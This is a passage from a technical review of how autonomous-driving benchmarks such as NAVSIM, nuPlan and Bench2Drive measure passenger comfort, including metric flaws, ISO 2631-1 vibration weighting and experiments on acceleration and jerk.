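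Zhu and colleagues then compared planners trained by imitation with versions further trained with reinforcement learning. Two of their measures help assess comfort. History comfort, from the second version of NAVSIM, joins the car's recorded motion just before the plan starts to its simulated motion afterwards, and applies the nuPlan limits to the combined motion. Heading jitter measures how much the planned path wiggles.

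| Planner | NAVSIM score | History comfort | Heading jitter (radians) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.984 → 0.891 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.983 → 0.977 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.983 → 0.979 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.982 → 0.978 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.957 → 0.977 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

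All five scores rose. For DiffusionDrive, history comfort failures rose from about one scene in 60 to one in nine. Nearly every plan passes the ordinary comfort check, so the extra failures probably occur when the new plan takes over from the car's existing motion. A passenger would feel that as a jolt, but the original NAVSIM score does not count it.

DiffusionDrive is an extreme case, however, since history comfort fell by only about half a percentage point for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive. The two DiffusionDrive versions are also separate public releases, so they may differ in more than reinforcement learning.

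NoRD is a clear counterexample. It improved on history comfort, jitter and most of the other measures, and had the largest gain in score. Zhu and colleagues point out that it started from a low score and had more room to improve. Most of its extra progress came from avoiding collisions and staying on the road in more scenes. In scenes where it did both, it made no more progress than before, and its average planned speed fell slightly. It also chooses from a fixed set of human trajectories, which may have kept it from learning to wiggle. These results fit the previous section's argument that comfort is at risk mainly where a worse ride improves something the objective includes.

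Zhu and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the comfort score and the driving to omission, thresholds and the controller that follows the plan. They tested each separately.

### Omission

NAVSIM's original score gives driving direction a weight of zero. To show the effect of this omission, Zhu and colleagues took trajectories that followed the route and shifted them sideways, some into oncoming lanes, without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs that matched on collisions, drivable area, time to collision and comfort, with nearly equal progress. The wrong-way trajectories went against traffic for 8.8 metres on average, but the mean difference in score was 0.00002.

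An omitted attribute can improve or get worse during training. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive model's score for driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967, while NoRD's rose from 0.946 to 0.963. How well a model satisfies passenger preferences that NAVSIM omits, such as avoiding nausea, could likewise improve or get worse.

### Thresholds

The formula includes comfort as a pass or fail check, which cannot distinguish between rides that stay within the limits, such as the two ways of stopping in the previous section. Most driving is well within them. Zhu and colleagues found that, on a set of difficult scenes, the motion quantity closest to its limit reached only about a third of that limit on average. This was true of both DiffusionDrive versions and of the human drivers.

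As a result, many plans tie. The newer DiffusionDrive chooses among 800 candidate trajectories, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, more than one tied for the top score. On average, about 147 candidates tied. The tied candidates' peak planned sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s², so a gentle plan could get the same score as one that exceeded nuPlan's own limit.

Zhu and colleagues' tests of the planner Plan-R1 on nuPlan show that including a comfort term in the reward may not prevent jerk from rising as the benchmark score improves. Comfort made up 2/10 of the weighted part of Plan-R1's reward, compared with 2/16 in the benchmark, but both used the same pass-or-fail comfort check. Reinforcement learning raised the benchmark score by 0.034 when other traffic replayed its recorded movements and by 0.067 when it could react. Average peak jerk along the road also rose, by 0.14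 m/s³ in replayed traffic and 0.21 m/s³ in reactive traffic. The share of drives that passed the comfort check showed no reliable change in replayed traffic and fell by just under one percentage point in reactive traffic.

The increases in jerk are only 3% to 5% of the limit, and a passenger might not notice them. But Plan-R1's reward did not penalize them, and it would not have penalized much larger increases as long as jerk stayed within the limit.

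An obvious remedy is to replace the check with a continuous score that falls as the motion gets closer to a limit. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores on the existing DiffusionDrive trajectories. The newer, rougher version kept 65% to 98% of its lead over the older one, depending on the formula and the set of scenes. A continuous score might shrink the lead further if researchers trained planners with it from the start, which this test did not try.

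### The controller between the plan and the ride

Both nuPlan and NAVSIM score the simulated car's motion, not the plan itself. A tracking controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan, and a simple model of the car moves accordingly. The controller cannot follow every small fluctuation in the plan, so much of the roughness disappears before scoring. For the smaller ReCogDrive model, reinforcement learning raised the average peak planned acceleration from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the peak in the car's simulated acceleration along the road rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

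Zhu and colleagues also edited the plans directly. Smoothing the newer DiffusionDrive's paths removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01. Evening out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans cut the fastest planned change in speed from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² but changed the score by only 0.0002.

If a benchmark's simulated controller smooths a jittery plan, that is not necessarily a fault. Passengers feel the car's motion rather than the plan, so the jitter does no harm if a real car's controller smooths it in the same way. However, the comfort score then depends on the controller, which is a weakness. Zhu and colleagues ran five pairs of planners in a simulator with replanning every half second, once with a tracking controller and once with playback, which puts the car exactly at its planned position.

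| Planner | Change in score with tracking controller | Change in score with playback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five, the benefit of optimisation turned into a loss. TOAD searches for better trajectories while driving, without further training. Under playback, Qwen-Drive left the road 111 times in 288 scenes after reinforcement learning, up from 26 before. Playback makes the car follow its plan exactly, which no real car does, so these numbers don't predict accidents. They suggest that some planners had learned to rely on one controller.

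The second version of NAVSIM catches more of this because, besides history comfort, it has an extended comfort check that compares the simulated motion from two successive plans and fails them if they differ too much. The larger ReCogDrive model passed this check in 77% of the original test scenes before reinforcement learning and 20% after it. Qwen-Drive's pass rate fell from 81% to 34%, while NoRD's rose from 60% to 65%. With this check included, the overall gains of both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive were no longer distinguishable from zero.

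### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator and has 220 routes, each built around one difficult situation. It reports comfort separately from its driving score. The routes are much longer than nuPlan's scenarios, and hardly any planner would complete one without exceeding a comfort limit. Bench2Drive therefore divides each drive into one-second segments and reports the percentage that stay within the limits.

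Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found several coding errors in this score:

- It calculated rates of change for 10 measurements a second, but the simulator records 20, which put jerk out by a factor of two.
- It smoothed the data over too short a period, so noise looked like jerk.
- It checked the yaw rate in place of yaw acceleration.
- It compared yaw in degrees to limits in radians, a factor of about 57.
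- It smoothed each one-second segment separately, which distorted the values at the edges.

The mistake with degrees alone makes it nearly impossible for ordinary driving to pass. A car that turns a 90-degree corner in four seconds averages 22.5 degrees per second, well under nuPlan's limit of 54. Bench2Drive in effect applied a limit of 0.95 degrees per second, so the car would have to take more than a minute and a half to turn the same corner and pass.

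A stationary car passes every comfort check, so each segment it spends standing still counts as comfortable. Across eight driving models, comfort scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. The two models with the highest comfort scores, VAD and UniAD, stood still for almost half the time and had the two lowest driving scores.

Correcting the code reduced the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal lengths of road, so that time spent stationary adds nothing to the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06. They designed the change to have this effect, so they do not count the drop as evidence that the new score measures comfort well. With only eight models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.06 would also be wide, from about −0.67 to 0.73.

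| Model | Original comfort | Corrected comfort | Time stationary | Speed relative to traffic | Comfort relative to speed trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 39.3 | 72.9 | 46% | 135 | +4 |
| VAD | 46.0 | 37.2 | 48% | 153 | −25 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.8 | 50.3 | 7% | 212 | +8 |
| TFv6 | 19.6 | 29.2 | 20% | 207 | −14 |
| Orion | 14.8 | 76.0 | 23% | 152 | +13 |
| SimLingo | 31.7 | 25.9 | 32% | 226 | −11 |
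| CaRL | 22.8 | 71.8 | 25% | 178 | +18 |
| PDM-Lite | 22.8 | 35.8 | 20% | 251 | +8 |

The last column is the difference between a model's corrected comfort and what a straight line through all eight models predicts for its speed.

The corrected score may still be too high for models that get stuck. UniAD ranks second on this score but completed only 11% of the routes successfully. If it tends to stop before the hard part of a route, its score mostly reflects the easy driving before that point.

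The same group now leaves the Bench2Drive comfort score out of its results, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

### Whether better driving is rougher

The original Bench2Drive comfort score had a correlation of −0.73 with the driving score, which made it look as if good driving required a rough ride. With the corrected comfort score, the correlation weakened to −0.42, which could easily be chance with eight models.

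Faster models tend to be rougher and to have higher driving scores, since slow ones leave routes unfinished. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore adjusted both comfort and driving scores for speed. The correlation between the two scores became +0.45, and a value that large arises by chance about one time in three. With the original comfort score, the same adjustment gave −0.80.

The strong trade-off between comfort and driving scores in the original results was probably an artefact of stationary cars, though a weaker one could still exist. SparseDriveV2 and TFv6 drive at nearly the same speed, and SparseDriveV2 scores 21 points higher on comfort but 7 points lower on driving. Orion and VAD also drive at similar speeds, but Orion scores higher on both.

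CaRL had the smoothest ride for its speed, 17.9 points above the trend. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues say that its reward has no comfort term, which would make it a good example of an omission that does little harm. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), who developed the planner in *CaRL*, give its reward at each step as

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T.$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each *p* is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, such as one for speeding, and *T* is a penalty for ending the drive with a collision or by running a red light. The total available for completing a route is fixed, so a rough, fast trip earns little or nothing more than a smooth one. This might explain why the ride can be smooth without a comfort term.

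But Jaeger and colleagues mention comfort as an example of something a penalty factor can cover, and *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the nuPlan version of CaRL as trained for comfort. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested CaRL in CARLA, where the penalties may differ, so the example is less certain than it first appears. The simulator also gives CaRL the exact positions of everything around it, so it has less reason to brake suddenly than the six of the eight models that have to work these out from sensor data and can misjudge them. PDM-Lite, the only other model given exact positions, is 8 points above the trend.

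Jaeger and colleagues also describe an older reward function that gave a planner points at every step for having the correct speed, which at a red light is zero. Some planners learned to wait through the green light because this earned them more points at the next red. A planner trained on Bench2Drive's original comfort score would have a similar incentive to stand still.

### Human drivers who fail the limits

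The nuPlan limits come from drivers in three American cities and Singapore. Canevaro and colleagues built a new test from drone recordings of traffic, with 1,002 scenarios from four German cities and 180 from San Francisco. Its streets have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. The human drivers' trajectories averaged about 65 out of 100 under nuPlan's standard rules.

They concluded that the rules penalised reasonable driving, so they loosened several. They raised the limits on braking from 4.05 to 6.0 m/s², acceleration from 2.40 to 4.0 m/s², and longitudinal jerk from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³. They also relaxed the rules on time to collision, driving direction and leaving the drivable area. The human drivers' score then rose to about 90.

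It is unclear how much of that rise came from loosening the comfort limits, because Canevaro and colleagues do not report their effect separately. They attribute the low score mainly to the safety rules. Even with the looser limits, the human drivers failed the comfort check in 9% of scenarios, compared with about 0.1% in NAVSIM. Some of these failures may come from the data. The drone recorded 12.5 positions a second, and Canevaro and colleagues interpolated linearly between them to get 20, which can add jerk that was not in the car's real motion.

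Planners that move little also keep their advantage under the looser limits. In replayed traffic, PlanTF had the highest comfort pass rate of the five planners tested, at 79%, but covered only 36% of the distance that the human drivers did. CaRL passed 78% of the time and covered 83% of that distance.

If the drivers really did brake that hard, the failures have two possible explanations. The limits may be too strict for crowded streets, where a sharp stop for a cyclist is sometimes the best a driver can do. Or the limits may be right, and the braking was justified but still unpleasant for passengers. In the second case, looser limits would improve a planner's comfort score without making its rides more comfortable. We would need to know how the rides felt to tell which explanation is correct, and no passenger rated a ride in any of these benchmark tests.

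## Whole-body vibration experiments and the ISO 2631-1 standard

The limits in driving benchmarks come from how people drive, whereas vibration researchers started with how motion feels to a seated person. Their experiments led to ISO 2631-1, an international standard for turning recorded vibration into a number meant to track discomfort. Suspension engineers rely on it, and some papers on planning cite it.

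### Curves of equal discomfort

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits on a platform that shakes in one direction at a single frequency, given in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The researcher starts with a reference motion and assigns its discomfort a value of 100. If the next motion feels half as bad, the volunteer rates it 50. After many trials, the researcher can work out how much acceleration produces the same rating at each frequency. Plotting these accelerations against frequency gives a curve of equal discomfort, which is lowest at the frequencies where people are most sensitive.

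*Occupants' comfort* (Papaioannou, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, describes a test in which 20 people rated vibration with and without a reference motion. Ratings varied more from person to person with the reference, possibly because the two motions can bother different parts of the body, which makes them hard to compare.

Taking the reciprocal of the curve gives a frequency weighting, a filter that scales vibration at each frequency by how strongly people react to it. Griffin, a vibration researcher, described this step for an earlier edition of the standard. If 1 m/s² at 5 Hz feels as bad as 2 m/s² at 20 Hz, the filter multiplies acceleration by 1 at 5 Hz and by 0.5 at 20 Hz, so both motions come out as 1 m/s².

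ISO 2631-1 has one weighting for vertical vibration at the seat, called $W_k$, and another for horizontal vibration, $W_d$. People are most sensitive to vertical vibration between about 4 and 8 Hz, and to horizontal vibration between about 0.5 and 2 Hz.

$W_k$ is widely used, but the evidence behind it is limited. A British standard has a very similar curve, $W_b$, which comes directly from two sets of laboratory contours. $W_k$ is a compromise between $W_b$ and a third curve, whose data come from an unpublished 1988 report. Papaioannou and colleagues say that $W_k$ seems to predict discomfort less well than $W_b$. It gives less weight to high-frequency vibration than $W_b$ does, possibly because the third curve came from tests on men only, and women tend to be more sensitive to higher frequencies.

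This probably matters less than it sounds, since the two curves are almost identical and both have predicted discomfort better than non-standard alternatives. A bigger limitation is that the experiments mostly used smooth vibration in one direction, while a car shakes in several directions at once, which generally feels worse at the same magnitude.

### From acceleration to a comfort band

The International Organization for Standardization published the current edition as ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997). The basic procedure has four steps:

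1. Measure acceleration where vibration enters the body. For a seated person, this means a sensor between the seat cushion and the sitting bones, with optional sensors at the backrest and feet.
2. Apply the frequency weighting for each direction.
3. Take the root mean square (r.m.s.) of each weighted signal, a kind of average that gives extra weight to strong motion.
4. Combine the directions into one total.

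For a recording of length *T*, the third step is

$$a_w = \left[\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T a_w(t)^2\,dt\right]^{1/2},$$

where $a_w(t)$ is the weighted acceleration at time *t*. The fourth is

$$a_v = \left(k_x^2 a_{wx}^2 + k_y^2 a_{wy}^2 + k_z^2 a_{wz}^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

The subscripts *x*, *y* and *z* stand for forward, sideways and vertical motion. The factors *k* weight each direction by how much it matters, and all three equal 1 for comfort at the seat surface. A fuller version, which *Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives* uses to compare planners, adds rotation.

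Suppose that the weighted values are 0.2 m/s² forward, 0.25 m/s² sideways and 0.4 m/s² vertically. The total is

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.4^2} = \sqrt{0.2625} \approx 0.51 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

An annex to the standard links such totals to likely reactions. Papaioannou and colleagues give the bands as follows:

| Total weighted acceleration | Likely reaction |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.315 m/s² | Not uncomfortable |
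| 0.315 to 0.63 m/s² | A little uncomfortable |
| 0.5 to 1.0 m/s² | Fairly uncomfortable |
| 0.8 to 1.6 m/s² | Uncomfortable |
| 1.25 to 2.5 m/s² | Very uncomfortable |
| Above 2.0 m/s² | Extremely uncomfortable |

The example falls into two bands, "a little" and "fairly" uncomfortable. *Scenario-driven optimization of passive vehicle suspensions* (2026) attributes the overlap to the descriptions being subjective. The ride is also ordinary. A survey of 25 road vehicles, cited by Papaioannou and colleagues, found a median of 0.39 m/s² in each vehicle's worst direction.

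ISO offers the bands for information only and sets no limits on exposure. It lists other factors that can change a person's response, including age, fitness, posture, expectation and "financial involvement".

### Jolts and the vibration dose value

Averaging acceleration over a ride can obscure a brief jolt. Suppose a car's weighted acceleration has a constant magnitude of 0.3 m/s² for a minute, except for half a second when a pothole raises it to 3 m/s². The r.m.s. value for the minute rises only from 0.30 to 0.41 m/s², although the pothole is probably what the passenger will remember.

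For rides like this, ISO describes two additional measures. One is a running r.m.s., which averages over a short moving window. The other is the vibration dose value (VDV):

$$VDV = \left[\int_0^T a_w(t)^4\,dt\right]^{1/4}.$$

The fourth power makes moments of strong vibration count for much more. In the example, the pothole triples the VDV, from about 0.83 to 2.53 m/s$^{1.75}$. The VDV also accumulates over the trip instead of averaging, but doubling the length of a steady ride raises it by only 19%.

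ISO uses the crest factor, the highest weighted acceleration divided by the r.m.s. value, to decide whether the basic method is enough. The basic method is normally sufficient up to a crest factor of 9. Above that, engineers should also report one of the additional measures. The minute with the pothole has a crest factor of 3/0.41, or about 7.4, which is within the limit. But if the recording lasts five minutes and contains the same pothole, the extra quiet driving lowers the r.m.s. value to 0.32 m/s² and raises the crest factor to 9.3.

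ISO acknowledged part of this problem in a note to the standard, which warns that the basic method may underestimate discomfort from occasional shocks even at crest factors below 9 and recommends the extra measures in cases of doubt. An amendment, ISO (2010), adds that the crest factor can rise with the length of the recording even for steady vibration.

The choice between the weighted r.m.s. and the VDV may not matter much on ordinary roads. Papaioannou and colleagues report that it made no significant difference in a study of 1,203 drivers, with two types of car and three road surfaces.

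### How well the weighted values predict ratings

ISO 2631-1 can predict discomfort well in the laboratory. Papaioannou and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 young men in several postures rated vibrations of different strengths and directions. The ISO values explained 89% of the variation in discomfort ($R^2 = 0.89$) but could not predict the effect of posture. A model that included posture explained 93%.

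Posture could matter more in automated cars if passengers recline. In measurements from six cars, vibration values rose as the backrest was reclined from 10 to 40 degrees. Passengers in Makris's seat study chose about 40 degrees.

Results with car passengers are more mixed. For *Ride Comfort and Active Suspension Systems towards Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, Enders (2022) put 64 people in a moving simulator that replayed recordings of a real car. The recordings covered three rough roads and three types of suspension: passive, semi-active (which adjusts its damping), and active. Participants rated their discomfort from 0 to 6.

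| Suspension | Mean ISO value | Median discomfort rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 0.61 m/s² | 4 |
| Semi-active | 0.59 m/s² | 4 |
| Active | 0.49 m/s² | 3 |

The ISO values differed significantly between all three suspensions. Passengers noticed the advantage of the active one but did not reliably tell the other two apart. So the values predicted which suspension people would prefer on average, at least when the difference was large. They were much less useful for predicting any one person's rating, because ratings of every suspension ranged from 0 to 6. Some of that spread comes from combining three roads, though the ratings for each road also covered the full scale.

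The simulator could not reproduce vibration above 10 Hz or vertical motion below 1 Hz, so the study tests the standard only in the middle of its frequency range.

Burkhard, Berger and colleagues (2021), a team that included Enders, found a clearer failure of the ISO standard when they exposed 50 distracted people to five kinds of shaking in a simulator. For three of the five, the ISO value differed significantly from the occupants' impressions. Distracted people also moved their heads significantly more, which a seat sensor does not pick up. When a model used an extra sensor on the head, its values did not differ significantly from the occupants' impressions. This is encouraging, but a study of 50 people could miss small errors.

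A second simulator study by Enders also suggests that the standard's lowest comfort band is too generous. In it, 49 people pressed a button when gradually increasing or decreasing vibration reached their comfort threshold. The average threshold was 0.20 m/s², and the middle half of the presses fell between about 0.15 and 0.25 m/s². Apart from outliers, thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.42 m/s². A ride at 0.3 m/s², which the standard rates "not uncomfortable", would have been too rough for most of the participants.

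Enders proposes a vibration target of 0.20 ± 0.05 m/s² for automated cars. Cars today typically reach about 0.3 m/s² on motorways and 0.5 to 0.6 m/s² on bad country roads, while suburban trains reach 0.1 to 0.2 m/s².

The target is somewhat uncertain because Enders measured vibration at the car body rather than the seat, and calculated each threshold from only the two seconds before the button press. The vibration also ranged from almost zero to about 0.5 m/s², and people in such experiments may press the button near the middle of whatever range they are given, so stronger vibration might have produced a higher target.

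The same study shows that people's statements can reveal little about their preferences. Participants believed they were riding in a compact BMW 1-series for part of the test and a luxury 7-series for the rest, but the motion was identical. All 49 said afterwards that they expected more comfort from a luxury car, but their average threshold while watching the road was 0.20 m/s² in both. The average differed only when they played a phone game, at 0.22 m/s² in the compact car and 0.18 m/s² in the luxury one.

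Over 70% also said that they wanted a more comfortable ride while doing something else. Their thresholds were consistent with this in the luxury car, but in the compact car phone users tolerated slightly more vibration. An engineer who relied on the interviews would have made the compact car smoother for them. However, these differences are small compared with those between individuals.

Expectations differ even more between kinds of vehicle. One proposed scale for bicycles, which Papaioannou and colleagues reproduce, classes 1.7 m/s² as "very comfortable", though the same value is "very uncomfortable" in a car. *How problem formulation shapes simulation-based optimisation of tracked vehicle suspension* (2026) cites a study of a wheeled military vehicle that placed the 50% discomfort level near a VDV of 26 over four hours, while ISO advises caution about health at roughly 8.5 to 17 over eight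 hours. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025) adds that the standards cannot account for how sensitivity to the same vibration varies with age, gender and weight.

The ISO vibration model also seems to fit poorly for short horizontal pushes like those from sudden braking. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* reports that the model could not account well for people's ratings of these pushes.

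### What a planner can change

ISO's comfort method covers vibration from 0.5 to 80 Hz. In a car, most vibration in this range comes from the road surface through the tyres and suspension. Braking, turning and changing lanes mostly cause motion below 0.5 Hz. Elsner points out that the road causes the vertical forces on passengers, while acceleration and steering cause the horizontal ones, which a planner can take into account.

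A lane change shows how much the standard's frequency weighting reduces slow sideways motion. Suppose a car moves 3.5 metres sideways in five seconds, with its sideways acceleration following one cycle of a sine wave, first towards the new lane and then back. The peak acceleration is about 0.88 m/s² and the r.m.s. value about 0.62 m/s². The wave has a frequency of 0.2 Hz, at which the horizontal weighting reduces acceleration to about a quarter. The weighted r.m.s. value is therefore around 0.16 m/s², well within the standard's "not uncomfortable" range. Averaged over a minute of otherwise smooth driving, it falls below 0.05 m/s².

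If the car changes lanes in half the time, the acceleration quadruples and the weighting removes a much smaller share of it, so the weighted value over the manoeuvre exceeds 1.5 m/s². The standard can therefore identify a violent swerve, but it is poorly suited to choosing between two ordinary ways of changing lanes.

The usual comfort term in a planner's objective, squared acceleration summed over time, is close to ISO's r.m.s. calculation without the frequency weighting. Adding the weighting would make the term match the vibration experiments more closely, but it would also remove most of the penalty for long, steady braking, which the planner controls and passengers feel. ISO 2631-1 has a separate measure of motion sickness for motion from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz.

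Measuring vibration can also take too long for a planner. ISO estimates that measuring steady random vibration down to 0.5 Hz in narrow frequency bands takes 227 seconds for 90% confidence that the error is under 3 decibels (a factor of about 1.4). A planner compares trajectories that last a few seconds, so it would have to predict vibration from a map of the road surface or from earlier trips.

In many situations, then, leaving vibration out of the objective does little harm, because every trajectory the planner could choose would shake the passenger about equally. In the worked example, even removing all the horizontal motion would only lower the total from 0.51 to 0.40 m/s², and better tyres or a better suspension could reduce it more.

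The exceptions are speed and the choice of path. Vibration generally increases with speed, and it also depends on the surface. Papaioannou and colleagues list measurements of 0.77 m/s² on asphalt and 1.32 m/s² on cobbles, taken on a child seat in a car travelling at 30 km/h. An objective that rewards progress and ignores vibration does not reward the car for slowing down for the cobbles or steering around a pothole. The nuPlan limits would not help, since none of them applies to vertical motion.

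### Planners and speed controllers that use the standard

Speed control is the most natural use of the standard in planning. *Road Recognition Based on Vehicle Vibration Signal and Comfortable Speed Strategy Formulation* describes a method that identifies the road from the car's vibration and uses ISO 2631-1 to choose a comfortable speed. The paper presents it as obvious that passengers feel uncomfortable once vibration exceeds a threshold. Given the spread in Enders's button presses, a single threshold would make the car needlessly slow for some passengers and too rough for others.

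*Improvement of Dynamic Characteristics of Purpose-Built Vehicles Using Semi-Active Suspension System* combines suspension control with strategies for crossing speed bumps and evaluates comfort using weighted r.m.s. acceleration and VDV. Including the VDV makes sense because averaging obscures brief jolts like those from speed bumps.

Other projects apply the standard to steering and braking, where it fits less well. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) compares ways of responding to a car that cuts in. In the three seconds before the impact, the weighted acceleration was 1.52 m/s² with late braking and 1.42 m/s² when the vehicle anticipated the lane change and braked earlier. Steering away gave the best result. These figures come from the vehicle's horizontal motion, not from passengers' ratings, and the paper calls the comfort bands "indicative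 rather than definitive". Both braking values fall in the same two overlapping bands, and three seconds is very short for a method designed for continuous vibration.

The measurement location also matters. *Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives* uses accelerations at the car's centre of gravity. ISO permits this where measuring at the seat is impractical, but says that relating the data to human response then requires extra calculations and knowledge of how the structure vibrates. Without these additions, two planners could get the same comfort value in cars whose seats feel quite different.

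Passengers' opinions are mostly missing from this work. According to Elsner, the 2016 planner penalised horizontal acceleration to follow ISO 2631-1. Its designers inferred from recorded motion that passengers would feel no shaking. In *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement*, Mata-Carballeira, del Campo and Asua (2021) developed a system that advises human drivers and reported potential improvements of up to 57.7% in calculated comfort measures. They also counted acceleration peaks above 1.75 m/s² separately to capture brief discomfort.

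*Critical ride comfort detection for automated vehicles* simulated cars on three road sites in Austria and classified comfort by ISO 2631 and by simple acceleration thresholds. The ISO results agreed better with measurements of road roughness, while the thresholds sometimes overestimated or underestimated comfort. This supports using the standard to find stretches of road where an automated car should slow down. Road roughness measurements cannot be used to determine how much it should slow down, because that depends on how passengers weigh a smoother ride against a later arrival.

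## Experiments on acceleration and jerk

ISO's frequency weighting filters out much of the low-frequency acceleration from braking and turning, so researchers have also tested that acceleration directly. In most of these experiments, participants feel and rate one movement at a time. Engineers can use these ratings to set limits on acceleration and jerk.

### Rating one push at a time

For *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) seated 23 university staff and students in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform moved them forward, backward, left or right, 136 times in random order.

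In each movement, or pulse, the platform sped up in one direction and then braked to a stop. The acceleration followed a sine or triangular wave, with peaks of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks of up to 15 m/s³. The platform could travel only about half a metre either way, so it could not combine strong acceleration with low jerk the way a long, firm stop does.

As in the vibration experiments, participants rated each pulse against a reference motion worth 100. Afterwards they gave a number to each of seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible", which let the researchers convert everyone's ratings to one scale from 1 to 7. For sine-wave pulses, the relation they fitted to all the ratings is approximately

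$$D = c + (2.30 + d)\,A - 0.05\,J,$$

where *D* is discomfort, *A* is peak acceleration, *J* is peak jerk and *c* is a constant. The term *d* is 0 for forward pulses, 0.25 for backward ones and 0.69 for sideways ones. An extra 1 m/s² therefore makes a forward pulse worse by 2.3 labels and a sideways pulse worse by 3.0.

Models of this kind, fitted to each participant separately, explained a median of 75% of the variation in ratings. ISO's vibration model explained 24%.

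A second analysis gave the highest peak acceleration for each label, in m/s²:

| Label | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

De Winkel and colleagues suggest "so-so" as the threshold for acceptable acceleration, which is fairly generous. They calculated each limit at log-odds of 0.5, where about 62% of ratings would have that label or a better one. At the "so-so" limit, more than a third of ratings would therefore be "bad" or worse. The limits at the top and bottom of the table are extrapolations, since no pulse peaked below 0.4 or above 2 m/s².

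Sideways pulses were probably worst because a seat gives less support at the sides than at the back. The difference between forward and backward pulses is harder to interpret because every pulse pushed equally in both directions. A forward pulse pressed people into the seat and then threw them towards the belt, while a backward pulse did the same in reverse order. Real braking, which lacks the push into the seat, might feel worse than the backward limits suggest.

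### Why more jerk felt slightly better

The researchers expected higher jerk to cause more discomfort, but on average it caused slightly less. In the individual models, jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants, increased it for six and had no clear effect for the other five.

The likely reason is that jerkier pulses are shorter. A sine-wave pulse that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds if its peak jerk is 8 m/s³, but only 0.46 seconds if its peak jerk is 15 m/s³. Some participants said that the jerkier pulses were too brief to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. A planner cannot use this effect when stopping a car from 50 km/h, because the car must keep braking until it has lost all of that speed.

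Jerk can also help people who are standing. *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (Hoberock, 1976) describes tests from the 1930s in which 110 people stood in a small car as it pulled away. They kept their balance at higher accelerations as jerk increased, up to about 2 m/s³, possibly because a sharper start made them brace sooner.

These results do not show that jerk is harmless, because De Winkel and colleagues did not test the abrupt changes in acceleration that occur in hard braking. They think higher jerk may still make those changes worse. Martin and Litwhiler (2008), in *An Investigation Of Acceleration And Jerk Profiles Of Public Transportation Vehicles*, point out that even an ordinary stop can end with a large jerk.

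### Recommended limits and why they differ

Hoberock reviewed 11 studies of speeding up and braking, mostly in trains, buses and cars. For public transport, most found steady accelerations of 1.1 to 1.5 m/s² acceptable, and Hoberock thought passengers were unlikely to accept jerk above 2.9 m/s³. The studies varied too much to support anything more specific.

*Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (Bae, Moon and Seo, 2019) used much tighter limits of 0.9 m/s² for acceleration and 0.6 m/s³ for jerk in every horizontal direction. A bus that keeps to these limits needs about 17 seconds and 118 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

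| Passenger | Motion | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seated, simulator | Forward pulse | 1.23 | – | De Winkel and colleagues |
| Seated, simulator | Backward pulse | 1.13 | – | De Winkel and colleagues |
| Seated, simulator | Sideways pulse | 0.98 | – | De Winkel and colleagues |
| Swedish train passengers | Sideways | 0.84 | 0.42 | Förstberg's thesis, cited by de Winkel and colleagues |
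| Seated facing forward, Japanese train | Braking | 1.4–1.9 | 2.9–11.8 | Matsui, cited by Hoberock |
| Seated facing sideways, Japanese train | Braking | 1.3–1.6 | 1.2–4.9 | Matsui, cited by Hoberock |
| Standing facing sideways, Japanese train | Braking | 1.1–1.5 | 1.2–19.6 | Matsui, cited by Hoberock |
| Public transport, seated or standing | Speeding up or braking | 1.1–1.5 | 2.9 | Hoberock |
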